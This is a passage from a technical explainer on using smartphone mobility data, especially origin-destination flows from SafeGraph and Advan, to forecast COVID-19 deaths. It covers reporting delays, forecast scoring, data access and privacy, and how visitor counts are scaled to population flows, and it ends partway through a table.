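# Phone-derived mobility flows as predictors in epidemic death forecasts

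## What forecasting deaths with phone mobility data involves

An epidemic death forecast is an estimate of how many deaths from a disease health authorities will report in a coming week. The forecast date is the day the forecaster makes the estimate, and the horizon is the time from then to the target week. During the COVID-19 pandemic, research groups, companies and government agencies produced such forecasts every week. Most used past counts of deaths and cases. Some added companies' estimates, based on smartphone location records, of how much people moved and between which places. The reasoning is that a respiratory virus spreads when people meet, people who move around more tend to meet more people, and the resulting deaths come weeks later.

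Forecasters usually give a range as well as a single number. For example, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a US project that pooled the work of many teams, predicted in its *2023 01 12 weekly report* (2023) that total US COVID-19 deaths would reach about 1,110,700 by February 4, 2023, with a 95% prediction interval of 1,106,668 to 1,114,844. Such an interval should contain the eventual count 95 times out of 100. The prediction came from an ensemble, a combination of 24 models' forecasts.

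### From contact to reported death

Estimates from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) imply that adults who die of COVID-19 typically do so a little over three weeks after the contact that infected them. The final update of CDC's *COVID-19 Pandemic Planning Scenarios* (2020), from March 2021, puts the average time from exposure to first symptoms at about 6 days. Among adults who died, the median time from symptoms to death was 16 to 19 days, depending on age. Wood (2021), in *Inferring UK COVID‐19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, drew on three small studies of fatal cases in which the average time from symptoms to death ranged from 17.8 to 20.2 days, which gives a similar total.

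The time from first symptoms to death varies widely. Among people aged 65 or over who died, a quarter died within 9 days of their first symptoms and another quarter died after more than 25 days. Deaths in any one week therefore come from infections spread over a month or so. Wood reconstructed the infection curve from British death records, and it differed substantially from the death curve moved back by a fixed number of days. Because these delays vary, forecasters often spread the effect of one week's movement over several later weeks.

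Reporting a death takes further time, and the delay varies too much between systems to give a single figure. In CDC's case records, the median time from death to report was 23 to 28 days for adults, which would put the report of a typical death about seven weeks after infection. *Establishing an ad hoc COVID-19 mortality surveillance during the first epidemic wave* describes a Belgian system that received 85% of death notifications within two days. In the UK in April 2020, authorities reported around 80% of deaths within four days, according to *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*. Delays can also grow as an epidemic worsens. *Estimation of delay-adjusted all-cause excess mortality in the USA* links every additional 4 to 5 weekly COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people to roughly one more week of delay in reporting deaths from all causes.

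Most US forecasters predicted another series, which the Forecast Hub derived from the cumulative death totals that Johns Hopkins University collected daily. The Hub took the difference between successive totals as the number of new deaths. Cramer and colleagues (2022) explain in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that Johns Hopkins tried to move large backlogs of late reports to their true dates but could not always do so. A forecaster who tunes the delay to one of these series and then predicts another can be wrong by weeks.

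At a four-week horizon, most of the people who will die in the target week are infected within a few days of the forecast date. Neither death counts nor case counts can reflect these infections yet. Based on CDC's median of two days from symptoms to a test, a positive result comes about eight days after infection, not counting any reporting delay. This week's mobility data, however, are relevant to these infections. At a one-week horizon, mobility data add much less, because the people who will die next week caught the virus two or three weeks ago and many have already tested positive or entered hospital. Mobility therefore leads deaths by more than three weeks but cases by only a week or two. The lead over cases matters more in practice, because 24 of the 28 models that Cramer and colleagues evaluated used case data.

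Infections also multiply. CDC estimates about six days between the start of one person's symptoms and those of the person they infect, so a month of increased movement allows four or more rounds of transmission, and deaths keep responding long after the first effect appears. In forecasts more than about four weeks ahead, most deaths come from infections that have not happened yet, so the forecaster has to guess how people will behave. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which projects epidemics months ahead under stated assumptions, notes that even the best models struggle to forecast accurately beyond three or four weeks, and lists policy and behavior among the reasons.

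Movement is an imperfect proxy for contact. A count of trips may not distinguish a visit to a park from one to a crowded bar, and masks or vaccines lower the risk of a trip without changing the count.

### What the phone data measure

The term "mobility data" covers two different kinds of number. A mobility index is a single number for how much people in an area move, usually relative to a period before the pandemic. For example, visits to shops in a county might be 20% below normal. An origin-destination flow is the number of people who live in one area and visit another in a given day or week, such as 1,200 residents of county A who visited county B. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, treats mobility indices and networks of movement between places as separate representations, alongside individual trajectories and contact networks.

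The difference between a flow and an index matters because the risk from visitors depends on where they come from. If 1,200 people visit county B from county A, they can bring infection if county A has a large outbreak, but not if it has no infections. An index for county B has the same value in both cases. Flows distinguish them, provided that the forecaster also knows how much infection there is at each origin. Once the virus is common everywhere, arrivals matter less and local mixing matters more, which an index may capture well enough with much less effort. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that mobility predicts epidemic transmission better than web searches, population size or distance from the source of the outbreak. That evidence is about how infection spreads, and deaths a month ahead are harder to forecast.

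The records also come from two sources. Mobile operators hold signaling data. Lu and colleagues describe how a phone leaves a trace whenever it connects to a base station, for instance when its owner turns it on, makes a call or goes online. An operator has these records for all of its subscribers, but they locate a phone only to the area around a base station. App-based data come from the phone's own positioning, mainly GPS. Apps with permission to read the phone's location pass it on to data companies, which gather readings from many apps. The positions are often precise enough to place a phone at a particular shop or school, but the data cover only people who use these apps, and that group changes as the set of apps changes.

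### The plainest model, and two senses of "exogenous"

The simplest way to use mobility is to regress deaths on their own past plus one lagged mobility term. With weekly data:

log D(t+h) = a + b · log D(t) + c · M(t+h−k) + error

Here D(t) is reported deaths in week t, M is the mobility measure, h is the horizon and k is the lag between movement and reported death, both in weeks. The forecaster estimates a, b and c from past data. Logarithms suit an epidemic because infections multiply, so a change in movement should raise or lower deaths by a percentage. Places with weeks of zero deaths need an adjustment, such as adding one to every count. If k and h are both four, the model uses only this week's movement, M(t), which is already available. If the horizon is longer than the lag, the forecaster must also predict movement in a future week.

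In a hypothetical example with 500 deaths this week, a = 0, b = 1, c = 0.01 and movement 10 percentage points above its average, the forecast is 500 × e^0.1, or about 553 deaths. With c = 0, it would be 500.

Forecasters call M an exogenous predictor, a term with two meanings. In forecasting, it usually means any variable other than the past of the series itself, and mobility qualifies. In econometrics, the stricter meaning requires that the series not influence the predictor, so the predictor at every date must be unrelated to the model's errors at every date, past and future. Mobility does not meet this requirement because deaths also affect movement. When deaths rise, frightened people stay at home and governments close schools and restaurants. Forecasts may affect movement too. Cramer and colleagues warn of a "feedback loop" in which published predictions change the behavior they are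 meant to predict.

A predictor that is exogenous only in the loose sense can still improve a forecast. However, the coefficient c does not measure what would happen to deaths if a government cut movement by a tenth, because it mixes the effect of movement on deaths with people's reaction to deaths. A forecaster who looks further ahead than the lag also cannot safely hold movement fixed, because a forecast of rising deaths is a reason to expect people to move less.

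### Measuring the error

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors, whether too high or too low. Forecasts of 100 and 200 deaths against outcomes of 110 and 180 miss by 10 and 20, so the MAE is 15 deaths. The MAE is easy to interpret, but large places dominate it, so a 5% error in California outweighs a 50% error in Wyoming.

Symmetric percentage error divides the gap between forecast and outcome by the average of the two, so that errors can be compared across places of different size. Despite its name, it gives a larger error to a forecast that is too low than to one that is too high by the same amount. If 100 people die, a forecast of 150 has an error of 50/125, or 40%, while a forecast of 50 has an error of 50/75, or 67%. The measure also works poorly with small counts, because any forecast above zero gets the maximum error of 200% when no one dies. Some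 researchers divide by the sum instead of the average, which halves every value, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

Interval coverage is the share of prediction intervals that contained the outcome. If a forecaster's 95% intervals for 50 states include the reported number of deaths in 44 of them, coverage is 88%, and the forecaster was somewhat overconfident. A forecaster can get high coverage just by making the intervals very wide, so the US hub relied mainly on a score that also penalizes width.

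That score is the weighted interval score (WIS). For a single interval from l to u, with α as the share of outcomes that should fall outside it, the penalty is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance by which the outcome missed the interval, if it did. Cramer and colleagues give an example: a 50% interval of 40 to 60 and an outcome of 30 score 20 for width plus 4 × 10 for the miss, or 60. The WIS then combines such penalties over K intervals with the error of the median forecast m:

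WIS = [½ · |y − m| + Σ (α/2) · (interval score)] / (K + ½)

where y is the outcome and the sum runs over the intervals. If the median in the example is 50 and there is only one interval, the WIS is (10 + 15) / 1.5, or about 16.7 deaths. A forecaster who had simply named 50, with no range at all, would have scored the full error of 20. Teams sent the hub 23 points of each predicted distribution, enough for a median and 11 intervals. A lower score is better, and because the unit is deaths, the WIS shares the MAE's bias toward large places.

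Researchers usually compare these numbers with those of a naive baseline, a forecast that takes no skill to make. The US hub's baseline predicted that every coming week would bring as many deaths as the latest one, with a range based on past week-to-week changes. If 500 people died last week, it predicted 500 for each of the next four weeks. This is the regression above with a = 0, b = 1 and no mobility term. Researchers often report relative WIS, which is 1 for the baseline. The ensemble's relative WIS was 0.61, which means 39% less error than the baseline. Of the 27 models other than the baseline in the hub's evaluation, nine failed to beat it.

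A model that uses mobility data may beat the baseline because of how it handles case data rather than because of the mobility data. To find out whether the mobility data helped, researchers run the same model with and without it, a test called an ablation. Cramer and colleagues point out that the hub did not collect such experiments because it was built to gather forecasts in real time. Nine of the 28 models used mobility data, but they differed from the rest in many other ways.

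### Who forecast epidemic deaths, and who still does

The largest public effort was the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020. More than 90 groups contributed over its first year and a half. They could forecast weekly deaths up to 20 weeks ahead. The hub's ensemble covered the next four weeks and supplied CDC's official public forecasts. A similar project covered Germany and Poland. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) built on both for a hub that began in March 2021. That hub predicted cases and deaths four weeks ahead in 32 countries, according to ECDC's *Forecasting COVID-19 cases and deaths in Europe*.

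Regular death forecasts in the US ended in 2023. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped producing its death ensemble in the week of March 6 that year, and CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* page dates the last public releases to March 9. The original hub closed to all submissions on May 1, 2024. CDC warned that even the ensemble had not reliably predicted rapid changes in trend and should not be used to judge when one was coming. An early signal from mobility data would be most useful at those times.

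CDC now runs a successor with the same name but different targets. CDC's *Behind the Model* explains that the agency chose hospital admissions because they are widely reported and usually numerous enough to forecast, while deaths are rarer, and because hospitals can respond to a surge by adding staff or postponing operations. Some teams also use other data, such as measurements of the virus in wastewater. In October 2026, CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026) covered admissions and the share of emergency department visits due to COVID-19, but not deaths. CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) and *RSV Ensemble Forecasts* (2026), which covers respiratory syncytial virus, also predict pressure on hospitals.

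Europe made the same shift more gradually. Around March 2023, the European hub's submission rules, *Targets and horizons*, made hospitalizations the priority but still accepted forecasts of deaths. That November the hub became RespiCast, which ECDC describes as covering flu-like illness, acute respiratory infection and "COVID-19 metrics". It is unclear whether those metrics include deaths.

Projections of deaths continued in another form. *Assessing the Impact of Timing and Coverage of United States COVID-19 Vaccination (2026)* presents the 19th round of the US Scenario Modeling Hub, in which eight teams projected hospitalizations and deaths from April 2025 to April 2026 under five scenarios. Each projection describes what would happen if its assumptions held. The real epidemic rarely matches any one scenario, so researchers cannot score these projections as they would a forecast.

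## Choosing a source of phone mobility data and getting access to it

In 2020, forecasters could download several kinds of phone mobility data for free within days of the movement. Most of those series have since stopped. As of late 2026, the main source of detailed flows between US places is a commercial product, which academic researchers usually access through a university subscription.

### Matching the data to the forecast

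Because flows help mainly while infection is arriving from elsewhere, they are worth their extra cost in the first weeks of an epidemic or when a new variant has reached some areas but not others. At other times an index may be enough. In *Improving mobility data for infectious disease research*, Kostandova, Corgel and colleagues (2025) argue that no single dataset suits every purpose, and they also match data to the stage of an outbreak. While a pathogen is emerging, they want data on the size and frequency of travel between specific places. Once authorities are trying to control it, the researchers also want data on contact rates, mixing between populations and time spent at different locations.

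The free indices measured different behavior. Google compared visits to places such as shops, parks and workplaces, and the time people spent there, with the same weekday in January and early February 2020 (*Mobility Report CSV Documentation*). Apple (2020) counted requests for driving, walking and public transport directions in Apple Maps. The geographic data company Descartes Labs took the greatest distance each phone moved in a day and reported the median for each state and county (Davis, *descartes_mobility_data*). Apple's counts may miss commuters who know the way to work, and the Descartes figure can rise when people drive a long way without meeting anyone.

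The datasets also differed in coverage. *Analysis of Performance Improvements and Bias* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2023) tested nine mobility datasets in forecasts of COVID-19 cases in US counties from March to November 2020. Of 3,143 counties, 3,116 had SafeGraph flows for every day of the study, 2,551 had Descartes distances, 2,064 had Apple driving requests and only 990 had Google workplace visits. Google leaves out places where it has too little data, so small counties are probably the most likely to be missing. Case forecasts improved by similar amounts across the datasets, and slightly more with Apple and SafeGraph. The study did not test death forecasts, but for cases, coverage may be a better reason to choose a provider than the exact behavior it measures.

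For flows, many US researchers used SafeGraph, a company that sells data about places. Its *Weekly Patterns* gave the number of visitors to each point of interest by home census block group. Its *Social Distancing Metrics* gave the number of phones from each block group that stopped for more than a minute in each other block group on a given day. A forecaster can add up either dataset to get flows between counties. In November 2022 Advan, a competitor, announced that it had bought the Patterns business (Advan 2022), and it now sells a successor called Weekly Patterns+.

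*Colocation Maps*, from Facebook's owner Meta, come closer to measuring contact than flows do. They estimate the probability that a resident of one county and a resident of another are in the same map square, about 600 meters across, during the same five minutes. Two people from different counties who work in the same office in a third county would count, although neither visited the other's home county. Many people in the same square never meet. The World Bank's *Movement Analysis* adds that the rates do not cover colocation across national borders and that phone positions cannot reliably distinguish short distances between people, such as six feet.

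Mobile operators can also supply flows, but each operator decides what to release and to whom, so there is no common product to compare. Omaar (2022) attributes the difficulty of getting mobility data from private firms to legal, financial and practical obstacles on the firms' side. Some researchers go through an intermediary, such as the Development Data Partnership, which connects international organizations with companies. The partnership reported in its *2025 Highlights* (2025) that it had added new suppliers of mobility, telecom and location data.

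### What is still available

The free programs ended one after another. SafeGraph stopped its daily metrics in April 2021. According to the *SafeGraph* documentation from Delphi, a Carnegie Mellon University research group that republished some of the company's data, researchers had access to SafeGraph's datasets from June 2020 through July 2022. Apple last updated its data in April 2022 and, according to the catalog kept by MIDAS, a network of infectious disease modelers, no longer provides it. A free copy, *COVID-19 Apple Mobility Trends Reports*, is available on Amazon's cloud service, where the data company Rearc maintains it. Google stopped its updates on October 15, 2022, but promised in *See how your community moved differently due to COVID-19* (2022) to keep the historical data public. Cuebiq, another location data company, has described the same trend across its industry.

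Meta still publishes new movement data for free, but too slowly for most forecasts. Its *Movement Range Maps* (2020) ended on May 22, 2022. Its *Movement Distribution Maps*, which begin in December 2022, give the daily shares of people who are at home, up to 10 km away, 10 to 100 km away, or farther. Meta updates them monthly, so the newest data may be several weeks old when a forecaster needs them. That delay could be as long as the time between a change in movement and the resulting change in deaths. Meta supplies data faster in emergencies. In May 2026, researchers used its counts of active Facebook users to track displacement during a California wildfire (CrisisReady, *Sandy Fire, Southern California, United States*, 2026).

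Advan's data therefore offer the most direct way to continue a US series that began with SafeGraph. Most academics get them through Dewey, which sells universities access to commercial datasets. SafeGraph says that people at subscribing universities pay nothing and that others can buy data directly. Access lasts only as long as the university pays. Florida State University's library, for example, started with a one-year pilot, according to FSU's *Dewey Data*. Buyers outside universities can contact a sales specialist through Advan's *Foot Traffic Data Feeds* page.

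| Data | What it measures | Places | Frequency and delay | Period | Access in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGraph Social Distancing Metrics | Phones staying home; phones from each area stopping in others | US block groups | Daily, 3 days | January 2019 to April 2021 | Product no longer supported; free county and state summaries from Delphi |
| SafeGraph Weekly Patterns | Visits and visitors to each place, by home area | US places | Weekly, 3 to 9 days | January 2019 to mid-2022 | Advan owns the business |
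| Advan Weekly Patterns+ | Estimated visits and visitors, by home area | US and Canadian places | Weekly, 3 days after the week ends | January 2018 to now | University subscription or purchase |
| Google | Change in visits and time spent | Countries, regions, some US counties | Daily, 2 to 3 days | Early 2020 to October 2022 | Free, no updates |
| Apple | Requests for directions | Countries, regions, cities, some US counties | Daily | January 2020 to April 2022 | Free copy from Rearc |
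| Descartes Labs | Median distance moved | US states and counties | Daily | At least March to December 2020 | Open license, historical data only |
| Meta Movement Range Maps | Change in movement | Counties or similar areas | Daily | March 2020 to May 2022 | Free, no updates |
| Meta Movement Distribution Maps | Share of people at four distances from home | More than 140 countries | Daily values, monthly refresh | December 2022 to now | Free |
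| Meta Colocation Maps | Probability that residents of two areas are in the same place | Counties or similar areas | Weekly | From 2020 | Nonprofits and researchers who sign an agreement |
| Mobile operators | Movement between areas around base stations | Depends on operator | Depends on operator | Depends on operator | Separate agreement |

### Delays and breaks in the series

The delay matters more than it may seem from the table. Advan's *Data Dictionaries* describe weeks that run from Monday to Sunday, with delivery on the following Wednesday. A forecaster working on a Monday therefore has to use the previous Wednesday's file, in which the last day is eight days old and the first is two weeks old. Some of the lead that movement has over deaths remains, but cases follow movement by only a week or two, so little or no lead remains for them. Google's daily index had a delay of two to three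 days, which made it much better suited to short forecasts while it was available.

A model also needs a history long enough to train on, measured the same way throughout. SafeGraph's daily metrics go back to January 2019, but the company produced them with two versions of its software. It used the newer version for 2019 and from May 10, 2020 onward, and the older one for January 1 to May 9, 2020, which includes the first lockdowns. SafeGraph acknowledged that more people seemed to stay home in January 2019 than in January 2020, and attributed this to the method, not behavior. A model that uses 2019 as its baseline would probably underestimate how much people changed their habits in spring 2020. It would also treat the effect of switching back to the newer version in May as a change in behavior.

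Google's index measures change from a five-week baseline in the winter of 2020, which has become outdated as people have moved house, changed jobs and begun working from home. Google advised caution when using the index over periods longer than six months, and advised against comparing countries, or rural areas with cities. These warnings apply to any model that pools counties and trains on two years of data.

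Advan has the longest history, but its flow data is less stable. The company uses a consistent panel to count visits, so those counts can be compared across years. To count visitors by home area, it adds other panels, which makes the home-area counts larger and more variable from week to week. Advan advises against comparing these counts across years and suggests reading them as ratios. Forecasters who need only an index of local activity can use the visit counts, but those who need flows have to use the home-area counts and correct for changes in the panel.

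### Why researchers see only summaries

Removing names does not make location records anonymous, because people's daily routines are regular. *The exciting potential and daunting challenge of using GPS human-mobility data* (Barreras and Watts, 2024) addresses this problem, and their laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania notes that a person's four most visited places are enough to identify most people. Companies therefore restrict access to individual records and release summaries, in which they further protect small groups. In its weekly data, Advan omits any home area with a single visitor and reports two, three or four visitors as four, before scaling up to the population. Google adds random noise to its summaries.

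These protections can affect a forecast of how infection spreads, since the first cases may travel along routes that few people use. Kostandova and colleagues illustrated this with a simulated population. They took a complete table of travel between places and degraded it in several ways, such as leaving out children, dropping routes with fewer than 900 trips and merging places into five regions. The simulated epidemic reached places at different times depending on which table they used. Forecasters working with real data don't have the complete table, so they cannot tell how much the omissions matter.

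Individual records would let researchers choose how to process the data themselves, but they are hard to get. Barreras described the process as "costly and lengthy", involving lawyers and technical experts, and estimated that it takes several months for a single dataset. The raw records then need extensive processing. Barreras and Watts found that research groups with similar goals processed them in quite different but defensible ways, and that such choices can lead to inconsistent conclusions even from the same dataset. Most researchers understandably prefer a company's finished measures, but they cannot check how the company made them because the methods are proprietary.

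The break in SafeGraph's data shows the drawback of this arrangement. Barreras and Watts point to neighborhoods in Philadelphia where, according to the 2019 data, more than 60% of households stayed home all day before the pandemic. By the time the 2019 data came out and revealed the anomaly, researchers and officials had already used the 2020 figures as evidence that stay-at-home orders worked. Outsiders with access to the method could have found the problem earlier.

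Barreras favors secure platforms, such as the one run by the data company Spectus, where researchers submit code and receive only aggregated results. The records stay on the company's servers, which solves much of the privacy problem. Researchers can choose their own methods, but they still depend on the company to keep the platform open. Barreras and Watts have a grant from the US National Science Foundation to build a platform that would give researchers access to several datasets and algorithms for processing them.

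### Regulation of location data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, has restricted several companies that trade in phone locations. In January 2024 it announced orders against X-Mode Social and its successor Outlogic, and against InMarket. In December 2024 it did the same for Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, and for Mobilewalla. The FTC alleged, among other things, that the companies had used or sold people's precise locations without making sure they had consent. The InMarket order bars the company from selling or licensing precise location data. The other three orders restrict data about sensitive places, including medical facilities and religious organizations.

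None of the four orders names SafeGraph or Advan, and none is about epidemic research, but they could still affect forecasters in two ways. First, visits to sensitive places can be useful predictors, and Abrar and colleagues tested religious organizations as one of four types of place. Second, companies that sell mobility data depend on others for their records. SafeGraph (2022) told Senator Elizabeth Warren that it built Patterns from data that aggregators supplied and had never collected locations from apps itself. If a supplier has to stop selling, the panel may shrink or change while the product keeps its name, and a model could treat the change as a drop in travel.

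### Repeating published work

Studies that used Google's index are the easiest to repeat because the files are still public. Repeating a study that used Apple's index requires a saved copy of the data. Without a SafeGraph subscription, researchers can get only aggregates such as Delphi's, which cover the share of phones staying home and visits to bars and restaurants, but not movement between counties.

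A subscription does not fully solve the problem, because the data have changed. Advan estimates total visitors, whereas SafeGraph reported the phones in its panel, so a model fitted to one cannot use the other without adjustment. Advan also reruns its method over past years whenever it adds new places, usually every month. SafeGraph revised old figures too. In *How to quickly get 1 year's worth of weekly device count data*, a question on SafeGraph's user forum, a researcher studying New York City described a large jump in the series after retroactive adjustments. A forecaster who downloads data for April 2020 today may therefore get different numbers from those available at the time. Testing an old forecasting method on revised data can make it look better or worse than it was.

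Licenses also restrict how long researchers can keep data and what they can publish or share. The University of Georgia tells its business school's users to delete Dewey data if the school's license ends, with exceptions for accepted publications and for funders that require researchers to keep data. These users also may not publish comparisons of Dewey's data with other sources, which rules out one of the main ways to detect a faulty series. Brown University's *Dewey Data* guide prohibits sharing the datasets, or significant derivatives of them, with researchers at institutions without a subscription. Other researchers can use some published summaries without a license. *Exploring Economic Sectoral Dynamics Through High-resolution Mobility Data* (2025), for example, used Advan's weekly data from January 2019 to January 2023 and released totals by type of business.

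Kostandova and colleagues propose that every study report where its mobility data came from and how the provider and then the researchers processed them. They also call for public repositories to preserve the data. Until such repositories exist, forecasters who want to repeat their own tests need to save a dated copy of each data delivery and check that the license lets them keep it.

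## Building population flows from phone locations

Each row of a flow table gives an origin, a destination and a number of people. To get that number from raw phone locations, researchers must decide where each phone's owner lives, how long a stop must last to count as a visit, and how to handle very small groups. Most of these decisions have been published for COVID19USFlows, a dataset that a geography laboratory at the University of Wisconsin–Madison built from SafeGraph's data. Kang, Gao and colleagues (2020) describe its construction in *Multiscale dynamic human mobility flow dataset in the U.S.* They started it because Google, Apple and Descartes Labs released only indices, and because SafeGraph tracked only about a tenth of the population.

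COVID19USFlows is a free dataset of daily and weekly flows between census tracts (areas of 2,500 to 8,000 people), between counties and between states. According to the dataset's paper, the data begin on March 1, 2020, but co-author Gao gives January 1 in *Mapping Human Mobility OD Flow Changes in the US*. The difference matters to forecasters who want a baseline from before the pandemic. Other researchers have used the dataset as a predictor. For example, *Evidence-driven spatiotemporal COVID-19 hospitalization prediction with Ising dynamics* uses it to predict hospital admissions rather than deaths.

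SafeGraph turned raw phone locations into visitor counts. Kang and colleagues then added up those counts by area and scaled them to the population. Their code is public, so others can repeat their part of the process, but they have to rely on SafeGraph's documentation for its part.

### Finding each phone's home

A location record consists of pings, each giving a phone's position at one moment. SafeGraph first removes unreliable pings. According to the documentation for *Patterns*, its monthly visit data, the company ignores GPS positions with an accuracy worse than 160 meters. In April 2020 SafeGraph also removed an Iowa block group from its daily data because it probably contained a "sink", a location that receives a disproportionate number of inaccurate pings.

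SafeGraph then estimates where each phone's owner lives. Every day it groups the phone's pings into clusters, keeps those between 6 pm and 7 am, and records the census block group with the most clusters. The block group recorded most often over six weeks becomes the phone's home for 30 days, after which SafeGraph checks again. SafeGraph needs at least five days of data for a new phone, and it treats the home as unknown if there is too little evidence. Because this method identifies a usual nighttime location, a nurse who regularly works nights may appear to live at the hospital.

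SafeGraph introduced this version of the rule in May 2020. It switched its weekly data in the week of May 4 and its daily data on May 18, about a week after the change of software version described earlier. The flows for the first lockdowns therefore rely on the old rule, which assigned all homes on the first day of each month. Under that rule, new phones joined the panel all at once, while the sample shrank gradually during the month as phones disappeared.

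A six-week window also reacts slowly when people move. Suppose a student left campus on March 15, 2020, to stay with parents in another state. On April 1, the previous six weeks included 25 nights on campus and 17 at the parents' house. If the phone sent similar numbers of pings every night, the old rule would have kept the campus as the student's home until May 1. Throughout April, a trip to the supermarket near the parents' house would have counted as interstate travel. Many students and some city residents moved that spring, so some of the long-distance travel in the April flows probably reflects local trips by people who had moved.

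### From pings to visits

To find visits, SafeGraph again groups pings that are close together, using methods such as DBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points and discards isolated ones as noise. A machine learning model then chooses the most likely point of interest for each cluster from a list of more than 5 million. SafeGraph warns that visits to a coffee shop in midtown Manhattan are harder to measure than visits to one that stands alone in a suburb. Inside airports, hospitals and indoor malls, where GPS is poor, SafeGraph assigns the visit to the whole building.

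It is unclear how long a visit had to last to be counted. Kang and colleagues give a minimum of one minute for both daily and weekly flows. SafeGraph's documentation, revised after 2020, gives one minute for the daily flows between block groups but four minutes for visits to points of interest. If the four-minute minimum already applied in 2020, the weekly flows exclude some brief stops that the daily flows include, such as a wait at a long traffic light.

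SafeGraph counts a visit to a shop in an open-air shopping center toward both the shop and the center, and warns that adding the two totals counts the visit twice. It tried to exclude workers from its visit counts until its May 2020 release, when it stopped because it could identify only some of them.

Many visits never enter the data. In *Spatial and Temporal Characterization of Activity in Public Space, 2019–2020*, Brelsford, Moehl and colleagues (2022) found that SafeGraph records 50 to 75% more visits, depending on the area, in the hour at midnight Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) than in the hours on either side. They suggest that some apps or phones report their location only once a day, by default at that time. Such a phone can contribute at most one visit a day, but it still counts as a full member of the panel. Midnight UTC is early evening in New York and late afternoon in Los Angeles,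 so these phones may also be at home more often in one city than in the other when they report.

### Counting visitors by day and by week

Kang and colleagues produced two sets of visitor flows. The daily flows come from SafeGraph's Social Distancing Metrics, which cover stops anywhere in a block group, and the weekly flows come from Weekly Patterns, which covers only points of interest. A visit to a friend's house, where a virus can also spread, can therefore appear in the daily flows but not in the weekly ones.

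The destinations in the daily data also include each phone's home block group. Someone who stays home all day therefore counts as a visitor to their own neighborhood, and a county's flow to itself includes people who never went out. A forecaster who wants to measure travel has to remove these rows first.

Both datasets count people rather than trips. The daily data count a phone once per block group per day, and the weekly data count it once per place per week. The table shows the resulting counts for one tracked person who lives in county A and travels to county B, summed over all block groups or places in B.

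| What the person does in county B | Seven daily flows added together | Weekly flow |
|---|---|---|
| Works in the same office from Monday to Friday | 5 | 1 |
| Visits three shops in one block group on Saturday | 1 | 3 |
| Visits two shops in different block groups on Saturday | 2 | 2 |

No fixed ratio converts between daily and weekly flows, and the two can fall by very different amounts during a lockdown. Suppose a person works in the office all week and visits the three shops in one block group on Saturday, then starts working from home but keeps shopping. The sum of the daily flows falls from 6 to 1, or 83%, while the weekly flow falls from 4 to 3, or 25%. The daily sum is probably the better guide to exposure, because five days in an office offer more chances of infection than one. SafeGraph suggests approximating visits by multiplying the number of visitors from each area by the average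 number of visits per visitor to that place, which applies the same average to commuters and occasional customers.

To get flows between larger areas, Kang and colleagues replaced each block group's code with that of its tract, county or state and added up the rows with the same origin and destination. This is easy because the first 11 digits of a block group's 12-digit US Census Bureau code identify its tract, the first five its county and the first two its state. The tables are very large, however. *ODT Flow Explorer*, a project that extracted flows from the same daily data, produced more than 6.1 billion rows for 2019 alone.

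Adding up the rows causes another kind of double counting. Kang and colleagues give the example of someone who visits a coffee shop and a grocery store in different block groups of the same tract. SafeGraph's totals do not show that both visits came from the same phone, so this person counts as two visitors to the tract instead of one. The problem grows with the size of the area. Someone who runs errands in six block groups of a neighboring county counts six times in the daily flow between the counties. A county flow is therefore closer to a count of stops than of people, and it can fall because people combine errands into one trip, even if just as many people travel.

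### Scaling up to the whole population

The last step turns phones into people:

population flow = visitor flow × (population of the origin ÷ tracked phones living in the origin)

For example, if a tract has 4,000 residents and 300 tracked phones, each phone represents about 13.3 people (4,000 ÷ 300). If 30 of those phones visit another tract, the estimated flow is 400 people. The population figures come from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. This method is still standard. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) uses the same multiplier, which it calls the "expansion factor", for visits from tracts to individual places. *The Causal Effect of Gun Violence on Everyday Mobility Patterns* recalculates the multiplier for every block group and day.

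The multiplier corrects for differences in the sampling rate between areas. If SafeGraph tracks 5% of the people in one tract and 10% in another, each phone in the first counts for twice as many people. The multiplier is accurate only if a tract's tracked residents travel as much as their neighbors, which may not be true.

The result depends on which phones the researcher counts in the denominator. SafeGraph's daily data include both the total number of phones residing in each block group and the number of those that sent data that day. If only 250 of the 300 phones in the example sent data, dividing by 250 gives 480 people instead of 400. Dividing by 300 treats the owners of the other 50 phones as having stayed home, whereas dividing by 250 treats them as having traveled at the same rate as everyone else. Neither choice is obviously right. Kang and colleagues define the denominator as the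 number of unique phones residing in the origin, which could describe either total.

The reported figures suggest that the daily and weekly data count phones by different rules. The number of active phones fell to a low of 13 million in the weekly data, in the week of April 13 to 19, 2020, and 16 million in the daily data, on April 18. Any phone active on a given day should also be active that week, so the weekly number should be the larger of the two. Anyone rescaling the flows should take the number of active phones and the number of visitors from the same data, either daily or weekly.

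The estimated flow also depends on the size of the origin area. Suppose a county has two tracts of 4,000 people each, with 400 tracked phones in the first and 200 in the second. If 10 phones from the first tract and 20 from the second visit the city, scaling each tract separately gives 100 + 400, or 500 people. Scaling the county as a whole gives 30 × 8,000 ÷ 600, or 400. If Kang and colleagues applied the formula at each level, as they present it, their tract flows may not add up to their county flows.

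Stanford Future Bay's *safegraph normalization explainer*, a guide for a university course, shows the size of this effect in real data. With a single multiplier for the whole San Francisco Bay Area, it estimates about 7.6 million visits to places in San Jose, California, in one week of May 2020. With a separate multiplier for each block group, the estimate is 6.5 to 6.9 million, or 9 to 15% lower. The guide favors the block group method because it is more detailed, which seems reasonable, but there was no actual count of visits to compare it with.

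### How privacy rules change small numbers

To protect privacy in the weekly data, SafeGraph adds random noise to the number of visitors from each block group to each place. It then applies the same rule as Advan, leaving out block groups with fewer than two visitors and reporting two, three or four as four. SafeGraph says the noise also affects counts above four, so a reported 10 may be 9 or 11, although Kang and colleagues describe these larger counts as exact.

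These changes are small for one shop, but they can add up to large errors. Suppose ten block groups in a tract each send the same number of visitors to one place, and each phone represents 13.3 people. The table leaves out the noise.

| Visitors from each block group | True total of visitors | Reported total | True population flow | Estimated population flow |
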